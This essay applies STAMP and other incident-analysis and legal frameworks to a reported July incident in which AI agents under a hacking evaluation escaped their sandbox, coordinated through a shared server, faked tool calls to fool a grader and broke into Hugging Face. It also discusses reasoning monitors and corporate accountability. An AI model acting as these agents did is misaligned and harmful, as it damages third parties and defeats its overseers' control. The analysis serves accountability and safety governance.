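Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in the early 2000s. She thought models built on chains of events left out too much of how organisations drift into danger. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. Managers, operators and automatic devices enforce constraints on the parts of the system below them, and an accident happens when a necessary constraint is missing or unenforced. An investigator can apply her method to the July attack using the facts OpenAI and METR published.

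The investigator first names the loss, the hazard that led to it, and the constraints that should have prevented it. Here the loss is the intrusion into Hugging Face, and the hazard is an agent under test acting on outside systems. The constraints that follow are that agents under test must not be able to reach outside systems, and that somebody must quickly stop any agent that does.

Next, the investigator maps who or what was supposed to enforce those constraints. The sandbox and the package server are at the bottom, followed by the monitoring tools and the staff who answer alerts, then the people who decide whether evaluations may run. The company's executives are above them, as are regulators and legislators in Leveson's own analyses. Orders pass down this structure, and information has to pass back up.

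The investigator then asks what each controller did and what it had to go on.

| Controller | What it did | What it had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Package server | Let agents see one another's activity and reach the internet | No means of keeping one agent's activity separate from another's |
| Internal team, late May | Saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet, and let the work continue | Direct observation |
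| On-call staff, 27 June | Advised that the evaluation did not have to stop | Had traced suspicious traffic to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board |
| Leaders of the 5 July response | Rebuilt the server and blocked a known flaw, after which evaluations resumed on 7 July | Did not know about the message board or what it meant |
| Monitors that read models' reasoning | Did not run on these evaluations | Nothing from these runs |

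According to Leveson, a controller can fail by omitting a necessary action, taking a harmful one, acting at the wrong time, or stopping too soon. The advice of 27 June is an example of the first, and the restart of 7 July is an example of the second.

The investigator next asks why each action seemed reasonable to whoever took it. Leveson assumes that controllers act on their own picture of the system, so the investigator has to reconstruct that picture. The leaders of the July response thought they were repairing a security hole in a server. Had they known what the on-call staff had learned on 27 June, they would have had to decide whether to restart agents that were cooperating to get around their limits. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) describes the same gap. A researcher could see odd behaviour in a transcript, a security system could see suspicious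 credentials, and an infrastructure operator could see a faulty service, but no one put these views together.

The last step is to change the control structure. OpenAI says that severe alerts now page its staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can restart one.

The control structure in a STAMP analysis also includes training. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training reinforced the behaviour. It is now adding training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken. A STAMP analysis would therefore trace the model's tendency to cheat to a constraint that nobody enforced during training, and the open route to the internet to another unenforced constraint. The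 investigator examines both without choosing between them.

### Criticisms of STAMP

Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson (2014) tested STAMP, AcciMap and a method based on Reason's layers on a 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in England. All three led them to look at the whole system. STAMP expressed the ideas of systems theory most clearly, but the other two presented the findings more concisely. Underwood and Waterson concluded that Reason's model was still usable.

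A STAMP analysis also depends on where the investigator draws the boundary. An investigator who stops at OpenAI's sandbox will recommend better isolation. One who includes management will recommend better escalation, and one who includes the state may recommend laws on testing. The investigator could also count JFrog, which makes Artifactory, as a controller because its software contained the flaws. Judgments of actual cause likewise depend on which variables the investigator includes.

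Hindsight also makes it easy to find a missing constraint, because after any accident an investigator can name one that would have prevented it. It is harder to show that a reasonable organisation would have had that constraint in place beforehand.

The method also doesn't rank the failures it finds. A manager who can make only one repair this month needs a measurement of how much each would help. OpenAI made such a measurement after the attack, by testing how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It reported that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the scaffold and system prompt of the public ChatGPT product. This is strong evidence that the scaffold mattered, although OpenAI's wording leaves open how typical the drop was. The result doesn't show that the model was harmless, since OpenAI didn't report the effect of swapping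 the model.

### The records investigators need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, apply the systems approach to agents and sort contributing factors into three kinds: system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as a malicious instruction planted in the agent's input, and cognitive factors such as a misunderstood request. The July attack had all three, since training had rewarded cheating, messages from other agents drew new ones in, and the agents had a false belief about the grader.

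These categories do not match the division between model and scaffold. For example, the false belief about the grader was the model's, but some agents formed it after reading the paper on the benchmark over an internet connection they should not have had.

Ezell and colleagues name three kinds of information that investigators need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. They also recommend what an incident report should include and what developers and deployers should keep in case investigators ask for it later.

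The July investigation shows how hard it can be to get usable records. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but many transcripts had gaps, and about 7% contained tool calls that the agents had faked, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the grader. Because there was so much material, the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

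Access to the system was the bigger gap. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had made inaccessible after the incident, so Wijk and colleagues could not query it or restart its runs with changed instructions or evidence, as Anthropic did when it revised its own diagnosis. They could establish what the agents did and the reasons the agents wrote down, but not what the same model would have done in a different scaffold.

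METR called for fuller investigations in late July, before its own began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's repairs would remove its causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. It need not end with one cause, because *root cause analysis* often just means looking further back than the last event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) expects investigators to cover technical, organisational and contextual factors, and calls the analysis of AI incidents nascent.

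### The accountability objection

Some critics think it is a mistake to focus on the agents' behaviour. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that a model's outputs are simply the result of human decisions, and that investigators who start from the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". They would rather treat the attack as a conventional failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held to account.

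Their evidence is a 64-day timeline, drawn largely from OpenAI's disclosures. It runs from 26 May, when staff saw the first warning signs, to 29 July, when OpenAI found a last copy of the model still running. Counting 64 days is somewhat harsh, because OpenAI had stopped the ExploitGym evaluations by 20 July. Nguyen and colleagues also place 1,200 agents on the message board that staff found in June, but METR counted those agents on the board that replaced it in July. Neither point weakens their best evidence, which is that OpenAI resumed the evaluations two days after discovering an administrator-level break-in on the server the agents used.

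Citing many causes can shield a company from blame, just as citing rogue agents can. OpenAI called the attack an outlier that involved "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Cook would agree that several things had to coincide, but OpenAI was in a position to know about each of them. Its results showed that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also set the agents' budgets, and some of its staff had seen the earlier message board.

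The terms of an investigation can have a similar effect. Six of the seven questions Wijk and colleagues had to answer concerned the agents and their instructions. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreed scope left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators also say that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by an awareness that a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, though they stand by their conclusions. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but depends mainly on OpenAI for what the managers did.

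Still, an investigation needs to consider the agents' conduct, because the repair depends on what they knew. They knew that Hugging Face was not part of the exercise, so the repair has to include different training or limits that don't depend on the model's judgment. If they had thought it was part of the exercise, a clearer prompt might have been enough to stop them. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. They are probably right about this attack, since OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI refined its monitoring after studying the incident. The claim is less secure for future models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls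 alone will not prevent similar incidents.

Singh also thinks that the phrase "going rogue" hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions of the attack, but wants investigators to connect the agents' behaviour to the company's decisions. Singh draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which repeated judgments that a technical problem was manageable became grounds for accepting the next one. Restarting a repaired server can similarly look like a return to normal. Singh proposes that a safety team review the findings of both research and security staff and have the power to refuse a restart.

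### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's reply

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the agents' escape and misled the public about how strictly it controlled such tests.

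California is suing under one law that forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices and another that lets it act against a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. It wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and make the company give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI told it of more than 80 occasions on which the company lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI had disclosed 27 of them publicly, according to Xinhua. If the larger number is right and the incidents were at all similar, it is hard to call this kind of event rare.

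OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's published reports, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with the Attorney General's office. Anthropic's incidents support the claim that the problem is common. But a careful company can anticipate a common problem, so this reply could help California's argument about foresight as much as it helps OpenAI.

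In its own account, OpenAI blames the model only in part. It admits that it had not extended its strongest safeguards to these evaluations, that it responded weakly to early warnings, and that the incident "should never have occurred". It disagrees with its critics mainly over how foreseeable the attack was and whether the company had been deceptive.

### Responsibility without a causal share

A company's responsibility for harm can rest on whether it had a duty to prevent the harm, had the means to do so, and could have seen it coming. The accountability objection is strongest if responsibility must instead match the company's share of the causes, because then every cause an investigator added would reduce what the company had to answer for.

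Each of these applies to OpenAI whatever caused the agents' behaviour. A company that asks agents to practise breaking into computers has a duty to keep them away from other people's computers. OpenAI also had control, because it trained the model, built the scaffold, ran the environment and could stop the evaluation at any time. Proving that the model was mainly at fault would shift the blame from one part of OpenAI to another.

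Foresight is the most disputed of the three. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) concludes from the incident that agents can behave in ways humans would never have expected. Few people would have predicted a message board with 70,000 posts, but courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if the details were a surprise. By 27 June, people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission and use a shared server to communicate. OpenAI later found that agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as May. Whether the company should have discovered this at the time is a question about its monitoring. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also depends on what someone believed beforehand.

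This also answers the worry about the word "misaligned". Once a developer knows that its model tends to break rules, it has a greater duty to prevent harm, just as the owner of a dog that has bitten people has to take more care than the owner of one that has not. The finding helps a company escape blame only if the harm came before anyone could have known about the tendency, and in the July attack the warnings came before the harm.

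Anthropic took this approach in July, when it disclosed the break-ins by its own models. It wrote that many factors had contributed but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Its evaluation partner had also misunderstood the set-up, and the two could have spent months arguing over their shares of the blame. Anthropic committed to fixes but not to compensation, and the words "as if" fall short of an admission. Still, the statement shows that a company can take full responsibility for preventing a repeat while its investigators disagree about the causes.

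California's case likewise doesn't require assigning percentages to the model and the scaffold. The penalties the state seeks depend on the number of violations, and the orders it seeks concern what OpenAI does next. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law nonprofit has separately sued to hold OpenAI liable for the attack. The headline uses the word "rogue", which Nguyen and colleagues reject, but here the agents' rogue behavior counts against the company because the nonprofit argues that OpenAI knew about it.

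### How tort law treats joint causes

Dividing responsibility becomes harder to avoid when different companies made the model and the scaffold. Tort law, which decides when one party must compensate another for harm, already has rules for joint causes. They vary between countries and between American states, but the main American ones are easy to apply to an example.

Suppose an agent runs the plumbing in an office building. One company developed the model, and another built the scaffold. The model opens a valve it should have left closed, the scaffold has no limit on water flow, and the resulting flood does $10,000 of damage to a neighbour's shop. Either a more careful model or a flow limit would have prevented the flood.

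A court would normally start with the but-for test, under which each company's conduct was a cause of the flood. Neither could avoid that finding by pointing to the other, because the law does not require a cause to be the only one. In a negligence case, though, the court asks what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care, so it has to decide what care the builder owed before it can decide whether the missing limit caused the flood. That duty sets the reference configuration, which a question about causes alone leaves unstated. If builders had no duty to install flow limits, the missing limit would not count against this builder, even though adding it would have kept the shop dry.

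An injured person who claims that a product's design was defective must often show that a reasonable alternative design existed. An engineer's swap test could provide that evidence if the replacement was one that a reasonable company would have used.

Suppose instead that the model opened one valve and a scaffold fault opened another at the same moment, and either alone would have caused the whole flood. Neither fault is then a but-for cause. Courts faced this problem long ago, when two fires merged and burned down a house. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats each of two sufficient causes as a cause, so neither wrongdoer can use the other's act as an excuse. By the same reasoning, a model that ignores the refund policy and a scaffold that supplies an outdated one would both count as causes.

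Sometimes nobody can tell which fault did the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California fired carelessly towards a third, and a pellet from one of the guns hit him in the eye. The court held both liable unless one could prove that the pellet was not his. The same reasoning might help someone harmed by an AI agent with incomplete logs, but the rule applied because both hunters had been careless, and a careful hunter would not have been liable.

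After a court decides who is liable, it must decide who pays. Suppose a jury assigns 70% of the responsibility for the flood to the builder and 30% to the developer. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the full $10,000 from either company, which can then try to recover the other's share. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. If the builder is bankrupt, the neighbour gets $10,000 from the developer under the first rule and $3,000 under the second. California uses joint and several liability for economic losses such as repair bills, and several liability for losses such as pain and distress.

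If each valve had flooded a different room, the court could divide the damage by cause and charge each company for its own room. It can't do that with one flood that needed both faults. Under the *Restatement*, juries consider how risky each party's conduct was, how far it knew of or was indifferent to the risk, and how strongly its conduct was connected to the harm. Only the last factor is about causes. If the neighbour's lawyers found an email showing that the developer had known about the valve problem for a year, the jury might raise the developer's share from 30% to 60%, even though the flood had happened in the same way.
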